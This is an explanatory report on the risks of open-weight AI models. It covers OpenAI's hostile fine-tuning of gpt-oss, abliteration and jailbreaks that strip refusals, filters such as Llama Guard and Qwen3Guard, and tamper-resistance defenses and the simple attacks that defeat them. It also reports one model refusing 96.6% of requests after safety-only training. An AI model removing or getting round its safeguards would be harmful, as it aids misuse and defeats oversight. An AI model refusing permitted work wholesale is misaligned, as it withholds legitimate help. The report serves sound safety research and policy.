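A modified model can be more dangerous than the original because it gives answers the original withheld, or because someone has trained it to do something the original couldn't. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, makes a similar distinction between a model's disposition (whether it will help) and its operational uplift (how much its help adds).

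Suppose a model attempts a share a of a set of dangerous questions and gets a share q of those attempts right. The share of all the questions that it answers correctly is then

a × q

In a made-up example, a safety-trained model attempts 5% of the questions (a) and gets 30% of its attempts right (q), for a score of 1.5%. Removing its refusals raises a to nearly 100% and the score to about 30%. To reach 40%, someone has to raise q, for example by teaching the model more biology or giving it better tools. In 2025 OpenAI tried to raise both a and q for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before publishing it.

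### How OpenAI attacked its own model

gpt-oss is a pair of reasoning models. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights and fits on a single server processor with 80 GB of memory. Developers had usually judged the safety of an open model by how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this ignores what an attacker can do to the model afterwards. They therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, tested the results, and kept the modified weights private.

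OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, held up. OpenAI then tried to make the model as good as possible at biology and hacking, the two areas where it thought a modified gpt-oss might become severely dangerous. For biology, it trained the model on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For hacking, it used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

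Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker far better equipped than a hobbyist with Heretic. They assume technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, whereas Volkov had removed the refusals from a 70-billion-weight model for less than $2.50. They also assume that the attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. The main obstacle must be a lack of expertise in training such models, because the computing cost could fall within that budget. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million processor hours, which would cost about $5 million at $2.50 an hour.

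OpenAI wanted to know whether such an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help toward creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it.

### What the extra training changed

The biology tests help separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of adding capability, because the released model refused often on only one of them. The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts.

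| Test | Did the released model refuse? | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Almost always | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | Rarely | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Rarely | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts |
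| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Rarely | 36% for a strong expert | Below the experts |

On the long written answers, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned model beat the experts. The released model probably knew much of the material already, so the difference between the two scores is not a good measure of how much dangerous biology the training taught it. Refusals hadn't held down the score on finding errors in protocols, and there the model remained below expert level even after training aimed at that skill.

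Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and the use of a web browser. A browser lets a model look up information missing from its weights, so an attacker can raise q somewhat without teaching the model any biology. The original model's weights therefore don't strictly limit what a modified copy can do.

The hacking tests provide cleaner evidence about added ability, because gpt-oss never refused them. Training the model on hacking raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. No version completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, and practice at hacking didn't fix these general weaknesses. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily to work through long tasks, so there may have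 been little left to gain. A model that had received less of this training might improve more.

An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimate that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. That many attempts could be practical for someone with a large budget who uses a private machine to search public source code for flaws. On a live network, hundreds of failed break-ins would probably attract attention.

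### Compared with which models?

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High in both areas. gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how in biology, but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests and on the professional hacking challenges. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more sets of questions. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after the fine-tuning.

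OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already get from other open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little risk. That conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The comparison was uneven, mostly in ways that made gpt-oss look more dangerous than other open models. OpenAI didn't fine-tune those models for biology, and it gave most of them no browser. When a model refused, the researchers used jailbreaks, which can lower accuracy. An attacker who put the same effort into Kimi K2 might have got more out of it than its scores suggest, so gpt-oss may have added even less capability than it seemed to.

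Rival open models also improved while OpenAI was testing. R1 was at first the main open model in the comparison, but then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, both of which were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. Releasing gpt-oss therefore appeared to add less to the capabilities already openly available, even though the model was no less capable than before.

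A series of such decisions can greatly increase the total risk. Suppose each new open model scores at most 3 points higher on a test of dangerous ability than the best one before it. After ten releases, the best score could be 30 points higher, even though each developer could truthfully say its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

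### What the outside reviewers wanted

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to review the method before release. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. It added training data on correcting laboratory protocols, introduced a troubleshooting test that used unpublished protocols, and reported refusals separately from other failures.

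OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. The most important was to use stronger scaffolding in all the tests. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it, for example, make several attempts and choose the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain. The second was to drop a protocol test that reviewers considered an imperfect picture of laboratory work. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a gap. The third was to estimate how far open models could fill in where closed ones refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused on most of these tests, so it would learn little from the estimate.

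The scaffolding objection matters because a weak attack in a worst-case test makes the model look safer than it is. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools. They also suggest that further pretraining, including on hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might have added more ability. thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, describes the models as having "very little inherent world knowledge". If that is right, an attacker might gain more by supplying missing knowledge than by training the model's reasoning, which was already good.

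The review's independence was also limited. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations but describes the scope of its work as intentionally narrow. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public account. The review is good evidence that OpenAI improved its method in response to criticism, but it does not independently establish that gpt-oss was safe to publish.

### What removing refusals costs

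OpenAI removed refusals from gpt-oss without much loss of general ability, but a hobbyist with less skill and a cheaper method may reduce that ability more. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested which of 16 models each of four abliteration tools could process, but measured general skills before and after the edit for only three of the models, using three of the tools. The table gives the changes for those nine combinations.

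| Test | Range of changes (percentage points) | Median change | Typical standard error of a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −18.8 to +1.5 | −0.4 | 1.3 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | −1.6 to 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | −1.5 to +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. The exception is one copy whose mathematics score fell from 70.9% to 52.1%. Young tried each combination only once, so the results don't show whether a particular tool or model would do as badly again.

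Mathematics may suffer more than the other skills because one wrong step can spoil the answer. A model that gets each step right 96% of the time will solve an eight-step problem about 72% of the time (0.96⁸). If the edit lowers its accuracy per step to 92%, that falls to 51% (0.92⁸). On a test that needs only one recalled fact, the score would drop by just four points. Young also suggests that refusing and mathematical reasoning may overlap inside the model, which would fit the losses that Yamaguchi and colleagues found in reasoning models.

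Young also measured how far one of the tools had changed eight models' responses to harmless requests. For each possible first token i, he compared the original model's probability P(i) with the modified model's probability Q(i):

D = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

D is zero if nothing has changed. If the original model opens with one word 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and the modified model opens with each equally often, D is 0.02. If the probabilities go from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, D is 1.76. D ranged from 0.04 to 1.65 across the eight models, so the edit barely changed some of them and seriously disrupted others.

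The models whose harmless responses changed most also tended to keep the most refusals (correlation 0.87). A modified copy that still refuses many requests may therefore be the result of a failed edit that damaged the model, rather than a gentle edit. However, Young counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and the count included answers that merely came with a warning.

The three skill tests can also miss some kinds of damage. In a 2026 comparison, a popular abliterated copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored only 0.7 points below the original on MMLU. But it scored 5.8 and 6.9 points lower on two versions of TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions on which Arditi and colleagues had also found losses. Such a copy might give worse answers to questions that have nothing to do with refusals, such as one about a dubious health cure.

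Getting past refusals doesn't have to make a model less accurate. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse ordinary questions about mathematics and biology, whose answers they could check. They then got around these artificial refusals in several ways and measured what they call the jailbreak tax:

(original accuracy − accuracy after the bypass) / original accuracy

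The second accuracy counts only the questions that the model answered. Some jailbreak prompts reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%, a drop that would take a model from 94% of questions right to less than 8%. Fine-tuning to remove the refusals, by contrast, largely preserved accuracy. The refusals in this experiment had been added recently, so they may have been easier to remove cleanly than a developer's full safety training.

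Jailbreaks seem to degrade stronger models' answers less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found an average loss of 33.1% in the weakest Claude model they tested and 7.7% in the strongest. A developer therefore can't count on a model becoming useless once someone removes or bypasses its refusals. If the first modified copy of a popular model works badly, other people can make better ones.

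### A rising ceiling

A copy that has only lost its refusals is no more capable than the original model, so the number of modified copies is a poor measure of danger. A hundred uncensored copies of a model that can't hack into a network are less worrying than one copy of a model that can.

Developers raise this ceiling whenever they publish a stronger open model. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. They reported its results alongside those of GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking a month earlier, and the leading American models, which are closed (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In another, ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into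 working attacks. The American ExploitBench score in the table comes from The Decoder.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |

Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of attack on ExploitBench, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. But K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 2% to 40%. The best closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

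The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks without human help if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A real company would be a harder target than the simulated network, which had no defenders and where there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers had also made sure that a route through it existed.

In these tests, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It was limited only by its skill, as gpt-oss had been in hacking. The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the gap in the table reflects a difference in ability. It may understate how much an ordinary user could gain from an open model, because the public versions of the American models keep those safeguards on.

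A year before, neither o3 nor the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more capable completed any of OpenAI's five simulated network attacks without hints. K3 sometimes completed a long simulated attack without special training by an attacker. The simulations differ, so the results can't measure how fast open models improved.

The results for K3 may also understate what a modified copy could do. The institutes published them four days before Moonshot released the weights, and the report describes no attempt to train K3 for hacking before testing it. A well-funded attacker could now try the kind of training OpenAI tried on gpt-oss. It might add as little capability as it did to gpt-oss, but only a test on K3 would show that.

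A developer deciding whether to publish a model therefore learns much less from the released version's compliance rate than from testing what the model can do without refusals. CTC Sentinel asks whether anyone should release a model that has dangerous abilities and no robust guardrails. Improving the refusals doesn't solve the problem if a copy with them removed would be too dangerous.

### How far behind are open models?

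Researchers often measure the gap between open and closed models as the number of months an open model takes to match a score that a closed model reached first. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used data from other organizations to put the gap at four to eight months, and found that it had narrowed over two years. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that a newer analysis by the same institute found that the gap in hacking ability had shrunk further during 2026.

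These estimates give a rough idea of how much warning society gets. If a lag of four to eight months applied to The Last Ones, an open model would match the American results of July 2026 between November 2026 and March 2027. Companies could use closed models during those months to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have an equally capable open model.

A single figure for the lag can mislead, however, because open models trail further in some areas than in others. On the most serious level of ExploitBench, nobody can calculate K3's lag until an open model catches up. An estimate from general tests may therefore be wrong for biology or hacking, and it normally describes models as released, without extra training by an attacker.

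The lag also does not measure how dangerous the closed models already are. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it had recently begun treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They called for ways to stop people from training open models for certain tasks, and for more investment in society's defenses against biological and cyber attacks.

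## Llama Guard and other filters shipped beside open models

Several developers of open-weight models also publish filters, which are separate models that check a chat model's inputs and outputs. A filter doesn't depend on the chat model's refusals, so it can still catch harmful replies if a company accidentally weakens those refusals by fine-tuning the model or compressing it badly. But the operator has to download and install the filter separately.

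### One request through Llama Guard

Meta released its first filter, Llama Guard, in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) made it from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. They took questions from a data set released by Anthropic and had a Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, which looks for weaknesses in its models, then labeled each of the 13,997 questions and replies as safe or as one of six kinds of harm.

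In the Llama Guard paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America. Before the question reaches the chat model, the application puts it into a longer prompt for Llama Guard. This prompt contains the task (judge the user's message), the policy (a numbered list of harms with descriptions), the conversation, and the format for the verdict. Llama Guard outputs "safe" because asking the question is harmless, and the application passes the question on.

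Suppose the chat model suggests stealing a tiger from a zoo. The application sends Llama Guard a similar prompt to classify the reply, and gets back "unsafe" and the category code for criminal planning. It can then show the user a standard message instead of the reply, or send the exchange to a human reviewer. Llama Guard only supplies the verdict, so the operator has to write the software that acts on it.

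The operator also chooses the threshold for blocking. Llama Guard gives the word "unsafe" a probability, and the application blocks any text for which that probability is above the threshold. If the probability for the tiger reply is 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 blocks the reply and a threshold of 0.8 lets it through. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

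### From fixed categories to the operator's own policy

Meta has since released Llama Guard 3, which supports eight languages according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, and Llama Guard 4, which also handles images. Meta's *Prompt Guard* describes a much smaller companion that checks for jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. Another companion tool, Code Shield, checks the code a model writes for security flaws.

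Google built its filter in three sizes from Gemma 2. *ShieldGemma* (2024) lists four kinds of harm: sexually explicit material, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. Google later added a filter for images, described in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025).

Alibaba's filter, Qwen3Guard, covers 119 languages and adds a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team found borderline cases by training a strict model and a lenient one, then gave this label to texts that the two models classified differently. Operators can choose whether to block controversial text, so a children's website can be stricter than a newspaper. One version of Qwen3Guard also checks each token as the chat model produces it. Most filters need the complete reply, so the operator must either make users wait or risk showing them part of a harmful answer.

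OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two filters, fine-tuned from the gpt-oss models, that let the operator write the whole policy. Each filter takes the policy and a piece of text and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and change it later without retraining the filter. Inan and colleagues had also tried new categories in Llama Guard's prompt, but they trained it on one fixed set. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens with definitions and examples, and warns that adding more policies lowers accuracy slightly.

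The reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the material its internal version examines. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing in some recent launches. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate.

Mistral released Shieldstral, a lighter filter of this type, in August 2026. *Introducing Shieldstral* (Mistral, 2026) describes a model with 3 billion weights that reads a plain-language policy, checks text and images, and runs on a single 16 GB graphics processor. Mistral claims in one place that Shieldstral outperforms models up to seven times its size, and in another that it matches them on text.

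### Accuracy and false alarms

Two measures matter most for a filter. Recall is the share of unsafe text that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Developers often combine them into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Alibaba's team compared its filter with others on seven sets of English requests and seven of English replies. The table gives average F1 scores as percentages. PolyGuard is an earlier filter made from a Qwen model.

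| Filter | Requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion weights) | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 70.4 | 62.2 |
| PolyGuard (7 billion) | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), controversial text counted as unsafe | 86.2 | 83.6 |

The report gives Qwen3Guard a score of 90.0 on requests, but for each test the team used whichever treatment of controversial text scored better. An operator normally has to pick one. With a single treatment, the report's figures average 86.2 or 86.3, slightly behind PolyGuard. Qwen3Guard still leads on replies.

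Filters tend to do well on data that matches their makers' policies. On Meta's test data, Llama Guard clearly beat OpenAI's moderation service, but on OpenAI's data the service was slightly ahead until Inan and colleagues added a few examples to Llama Guard's prompt. Google reported that ShieldGemma beat Llama Guard on public tests, but in Alibaba's comparison it trailed both newer versions of Llama Guard.

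Some of these differences reflect the developers' values more than the filters' accuracy. Qwen3Guard scores 88.6 on Alibaba's own Chinese test of politically sensitive requests, compared with 19.8 for Llama Guard 3. Alibaba's policy covers false information about government actions and historical events, which an operator outside China might not want a filter to classify at all.

F1 scores also don't show how many false alarms an operator would see. NVIDIA's hosted copy of Meta's model card reports that Llama Guard 4 flags 69% of unsafe English replies and 11% of safe ones. Suppose a service sends 100,000 replies a day and 1% are harmful. The filter would catch 690 of the 1,000 harmful replies but also flag 10,890 harmless ones, so about 94% of its flags would be wrong. The real proportion may be lower, because safe examples in a test are often chosen to be difficult. Even so, an operator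 with angry customers might raise the threshold or turn the filter off.

The same card lists 43% recall and a 3% false-alarm rate for seven other languages. It also reports that Llama Guard 4 does better than Llama Guard 3 on English text, but Alibaba found the opposite.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger filter and 43.6% for the smaller. The test applied several policies to each text and counted a result as correct only if every verdict was right, so these figures understate how often the filters judge a single policy correctly. With a hypothetical five policies per text, a filter that got each one right 86% of the time would score about 47% (0.86⁵). GPT-5, a much larger model, scored 43.2%. On two public data sets with a single verdict per text, the filters' F1 scores were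 between 79% and 83%.

Filters ranked differently across tests from 2026. *SafePro* (2026) tested filters on safe and unsafe requests for professional work, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard did much better than Qwen3Guard. General-purpose models acting as judges did far better than either, which suggests that the filters lacked specialist knowledge. But in a comparison from April 2026, a Qwen filter with 4 billion weights caught 84% of unsafe content, while larger filters, including gpt-oss-safeguard, missed up to 75%. Operators therefore have to test a filter on the kind of traffic it will handle instead of relying on a general ranking.

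### Who runs a filter?

Alibaba's report calls filters "widely adopted" but gives no figure. Neither Inan and colleagues nor OpenAI's announcement and guide for gpt-oss-safeguard report how many operators of open models use one. Download counts wouldn't show how many do, because people also use filters to grade test responses and to train other models.

Alibaba used its Qwen3Guard filter to train a small Qwen model, rewarding replies that the filter rated safe. The share of safe replies, as judged by another model, rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but the model refused 96.6% of requests. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalized refusals, 86.5% of replies were safe and the model refused only 5.3% of requests. This training builds the filter's influence into the chat model's weights, so someone with a copy of them may be able to remove it.

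Hardware requirements alone probably don't keep operators from using filters. The smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion weights and needs only about 1.2 GB of memory at 16 bits, and its reported score on English requests is 2 points below that of the largest. Whether the operator wants the protection matters more. A company that serves the public has customers, a reputation and possibly legal duties to consider, but someone writing scam messages on their own laptop has little reason to install a filter that would flag their own requests.

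The invented models from the start of this report, which answered 6% and 97% of harmful requests, show what is at stake. If a filter catches 69% of harmful replies regardless of which model wrote them, the shares that get through are

0.06 × 0.31 ≈ 0.02, or 2%, for the published model

0.97 × 0.31 ≈ 0.30, or 30%, for the modified copy

A filter can make a modified model considerably safer for a company's customers, though some harmful requests may get past both the model and the filter. Without the filter, the modified copy still answers 97% of harmful requests.

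### Safety as a property of the system

Developers often describe safety as a property of the whole system, including the software around the model. Meta's use guide for Llama 2 already recommended checking all inputs and outputs. According to the Llama 4 model card, as recorded in ConductAtlas' *System-Level Protections Recommendation*, Meta did not design the model to be deployed alone and recommends adding Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield.

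OpenAI published a "model card" for gpt-oss instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems that use the model. In the card, OpenAI warns that some developers will need to add safeguards to match the protections in its own products. It also tells developers not to show users the model's raw chain of thought without filtering or summarizing it. These are recommendations, and OpenAI says developers also decide "how, if at all" to use the verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard.

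It makes sense to leave some decisions to operators, because a hospital and a homework app need different rules and the operator knows who the users are. OpenAI also uses several layers of protection in its own products because any one of them can fail. Written instructions are one such layer, and they are weaker in gpt-oss. In one test, users tried to make the model ignore an operator's instruction, and the larger gpt-oss model resisted 78% of the time, compared with 92% for OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. A filter is more useful when users can more easily get the model to ignore its instructions.

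It is harder to justify counting the filter when a developer assesses the risk of releasing a model. If operators run a filter on a share u of conversations, and it catches a share k of harmful replies, the share of harmful replies that remains is

1 − u × k

If a filter catches 69% of harmful replies, 31% remain when every operator uses it, but 86% remain when only a fifth of conversations pass through it. A developer that doesn't know what share of conversations are filtered can't say how much the filter reduces the risk. When someone runs the model privately in order to misuse it, none of their conversations pass through the filter.

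OpenAI assessed the most severe risks of gpt-oss by testing copies it had fine-tuned to be dangerous, so the assessment did not rely on a filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists tests of deliberately modified models among the safeguards for open-weight release. A developer can take this approach and still recommend filters to operators, as long as it doesn't treat them as protection against someone who controls the weights.

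Developers can reply that a safeguard may be worth having even if people can remove it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) supports this with a simple economic model. Other things being equal, releasing a model with removable safeguards is better than releasing it without them if

δ × m > f × v

Here m is the harm from opportunistic misuse, δ is the share of that harm the safeguards prevent, v is the model's value to people defending against attacks, and f is the share of that value lost because the safeguards hinder them. If m is 100 and δ is 30%, the safeguards prevent 30 units of harm. If v is 200, the safeguards are worth having when f is 10%, since defenders lose 20 units of value, but not when f is 20%, since they lose 40.

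The argument that safeguards deter people who won't make the effort to remove them is stronger for refusals, which are trained into the model, than for filters, which have to be installed separately. A person who downloads only the chat model has no filter to remove. Developers could narrow this gap by supplying software that runs the filter by default, which would at least protect the customers of careless companies.

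Another reply is that responsibility should move to the companies that distribute and run the models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes identity checks and monitoring by these companies as "the main remaining levers" after release. A hosting company can run a filter on every conversation it serves, and lawmakers could require it to, but these filters don't cover copies people run at home.

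## Deep Ignorance and Kimi K3.1 Pro: safeguards meant to survive modification

Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals and run it without any separate filter. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that are part of the weights and survive deliberate modification, a property called tamper resistance. Some try to train the weights so that later training can't easily change the model's behavior. Others keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can provide little dangerous information even after its refusals are removed.

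### Rehearsing the attack

Suppose two versions of a model both refuse 99% of harmful requests, but after an hour of hostile fine-tuning, one refuses 5% and the other 70%. Ordinary safety training doesn't favor either version, because it optimizes only how a model behaves with its current weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method that favors the version that still refuses 70%.

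TAR starts with a model that already has some safeguard, such as refusal training. At each step it fine-tunes a temporary copy as an attacker might and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage, and repeats the process with other attacks. In simplified form, the training tries to minimize

λ₁ × (average danger after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary ability)

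where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. The second part is necessary because a developer could make any model tamper-resistant by overwriting its weights with random numbers, which would also make it useless.

The results depended heavily on how Tamirisa and colleagues measured the danger. When they tried to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible, the error jumped during the first few steps of a simulated attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. For dangerous knowledge, rewarding uncertainty worked better. This trains the model to spread its probability over many possible next tokens after an attack, instead of favoring the right one. It eventually impeded the simulated attack from the first step to the last.

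The team tested TAR on two kinds of safeguard, refusals and the suppression of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They tested the second with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about expert material that is close to dangerous knowledge but not itself dangerous. They ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of them not used in training, and reported that the safeguards held for hundreds of steps. At similar levels of general ability, TAR resisted the attacks far better than 12 other methods. This looked like a large improvement, since six steps had been enough to undo most of Llama 2-Chat 7B's refusals.

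Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the weights but limited computing power, for example enough for about 500 fine-tuning steps. They didn't try to stop someone who could afford a large share of the original training cost, since that person could train a model without safeguards.

### Results that depended on the test

Twenty-six attacks make a demanding test, but the headline comparison averages over them, and a real attacker needs only the one that works best. Suppose 25 attacks leave a model at 25% on a four-choice test, the score it would get by guessing, and one attack raises it to 65%. The average is

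(25 × 25 + 65) / 26 ≈ 26.5%

That looks like near-total success, although anyone who finds the last attack gets a model that knows much of the material.

Tamirisa and colleagues added some of their attacks after finding that these broke earlier versions of TAR. This is good research practice, but a developer can repair the method and try again only before publishing the weights.

In December 2024 Xiangyu Qi, who had led the early work on Llama 2-Chat, and other researchers examined such claims of durability and found that a defense could look strong under its makers' test conditions but weak under slightly different ones. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues cite that work and a later study by Che and others as evidence that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's text less fluent, and damaged unrelated abilities. They left TAR out of their own experiments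 because it was expensive and delicate to run. Across the wider literature, they found that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer could consistently undo existing defenses.

TAR's original tests also deliberately covered only attackers who fine-tune. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether attackers needed to fine-tune defended models. Using simpler, well-known methods, they raised the success rate of attacks from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case. At the low end of that range, most attacks still failed. But the results suggest a basic weakness in this approach, because a defended model may still contain most of the harmful knowledge it learned in pretraining, and making the model hard to retrain doesn't necessarily make that knowledge hard to reach.

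Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses and tested them in different ways, so it is difficult to say which is best. *TamperBench* (2026) describes the field as having a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", with studies that differ in their attacks, measures and assumed attackers. It offers a shared set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including pretrained models, ordinary chat models and models with added defenses. Shared tests make results comparable and make it harder for a developer to choose only the attacks that its defense survives. They can't show how a model would fare against kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet.

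Few developers seem to have run such tests on their own releases. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) reported no sign in public disclosures that leading developers of open-weight models had thoroughly tested what their models could do once the safeguards were removed. OpenAI published its tests of fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss a month later.

### Does abliteration need its own defense?

During training, TAR simulates only fine-tuning attacks, which change the weights gradually. Abliteration suppresses the refusal direction in a single edit, so a model that resists hundreds of fine-tuning steps might still stop refusing after abliteration.

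Latent adversarial training is closer to what such a defense would need. During training, the developer disturbs the model's activations in ways that bring out the unwanted behavior, and teaches the model to behave well anyway. Abliteration also disturbs the activations, by suppressing the refusal direction, so the model is trained against something similar. However, O'Brien and colleagues used the method to suppress knowledge, not to protect refusals, and they describe the gains in tamper resistance that earlier researchers got from it as modest.

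If developers were getting better at protecting refusals, their newer models should be harder to abliterate than their older ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) uses Heretic to compare the removal of refusals from Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 with their removal from earlier versions of those models, and finds that abliteration is "not uniformly" getting harder. That doesn't suggest steady progress. Even if abliteration became harder on every model, the protection would be limited because people could still use fine-tuning.

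### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to make a model that had never learned the dangerous material. They used biology relevant to biological weapons as their example and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design but learned from different text.

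A training collection contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so the team filtered them automatically in two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms from a long list of specialist vocabulary. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labeled examples, then estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. This second stage keeps harmless documents from being removed just because they contain the listed terms. For example, an article about hospital hygiene may mention pathogens several times without containing anything useful for making a weapon.

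The classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model, because it processed only the documents that the word search had flagged.

The researchers compared a strict filter with a more lenient one. The strict filter skipped the second-stage classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pretraining data and 9.4% of the smaller set used at the end of training. The lenient filter did the same during pretraining but used the classifier on the final set, removing only 5.0% of it. In both cases the team preferred removing too much to removing too little.

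The filtered models scored low on the biology questions from WMDP, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But a filter that removes one document in twelve will also remove some legitimate biology, so a virology student would probably get worse answers from such a model.

The models were also fairly weak to begin with. The researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it reached 50% on the biology questions. Each question has four options, so a model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest would get

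1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2

Researchers have yet to show how well filtering works on a much larger model that can piece together missing facts from general science. On multiple-choice tests, a model can sometimes rule out wrong options without knowing the subject, so O'Brien and colleagues also used a subset of questions that are harder to guess this way, and a version in which the model doesn't choose from a list.

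### Relearning what the filter removed

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best defenses added after training.

Jain and colleagues proposed a wrapper account, in which fine-tuning a safety-trained model mostly uncovers an ability it already has. A model trained on filtered data lacks that ability, so an attacker has to teach it the subject.

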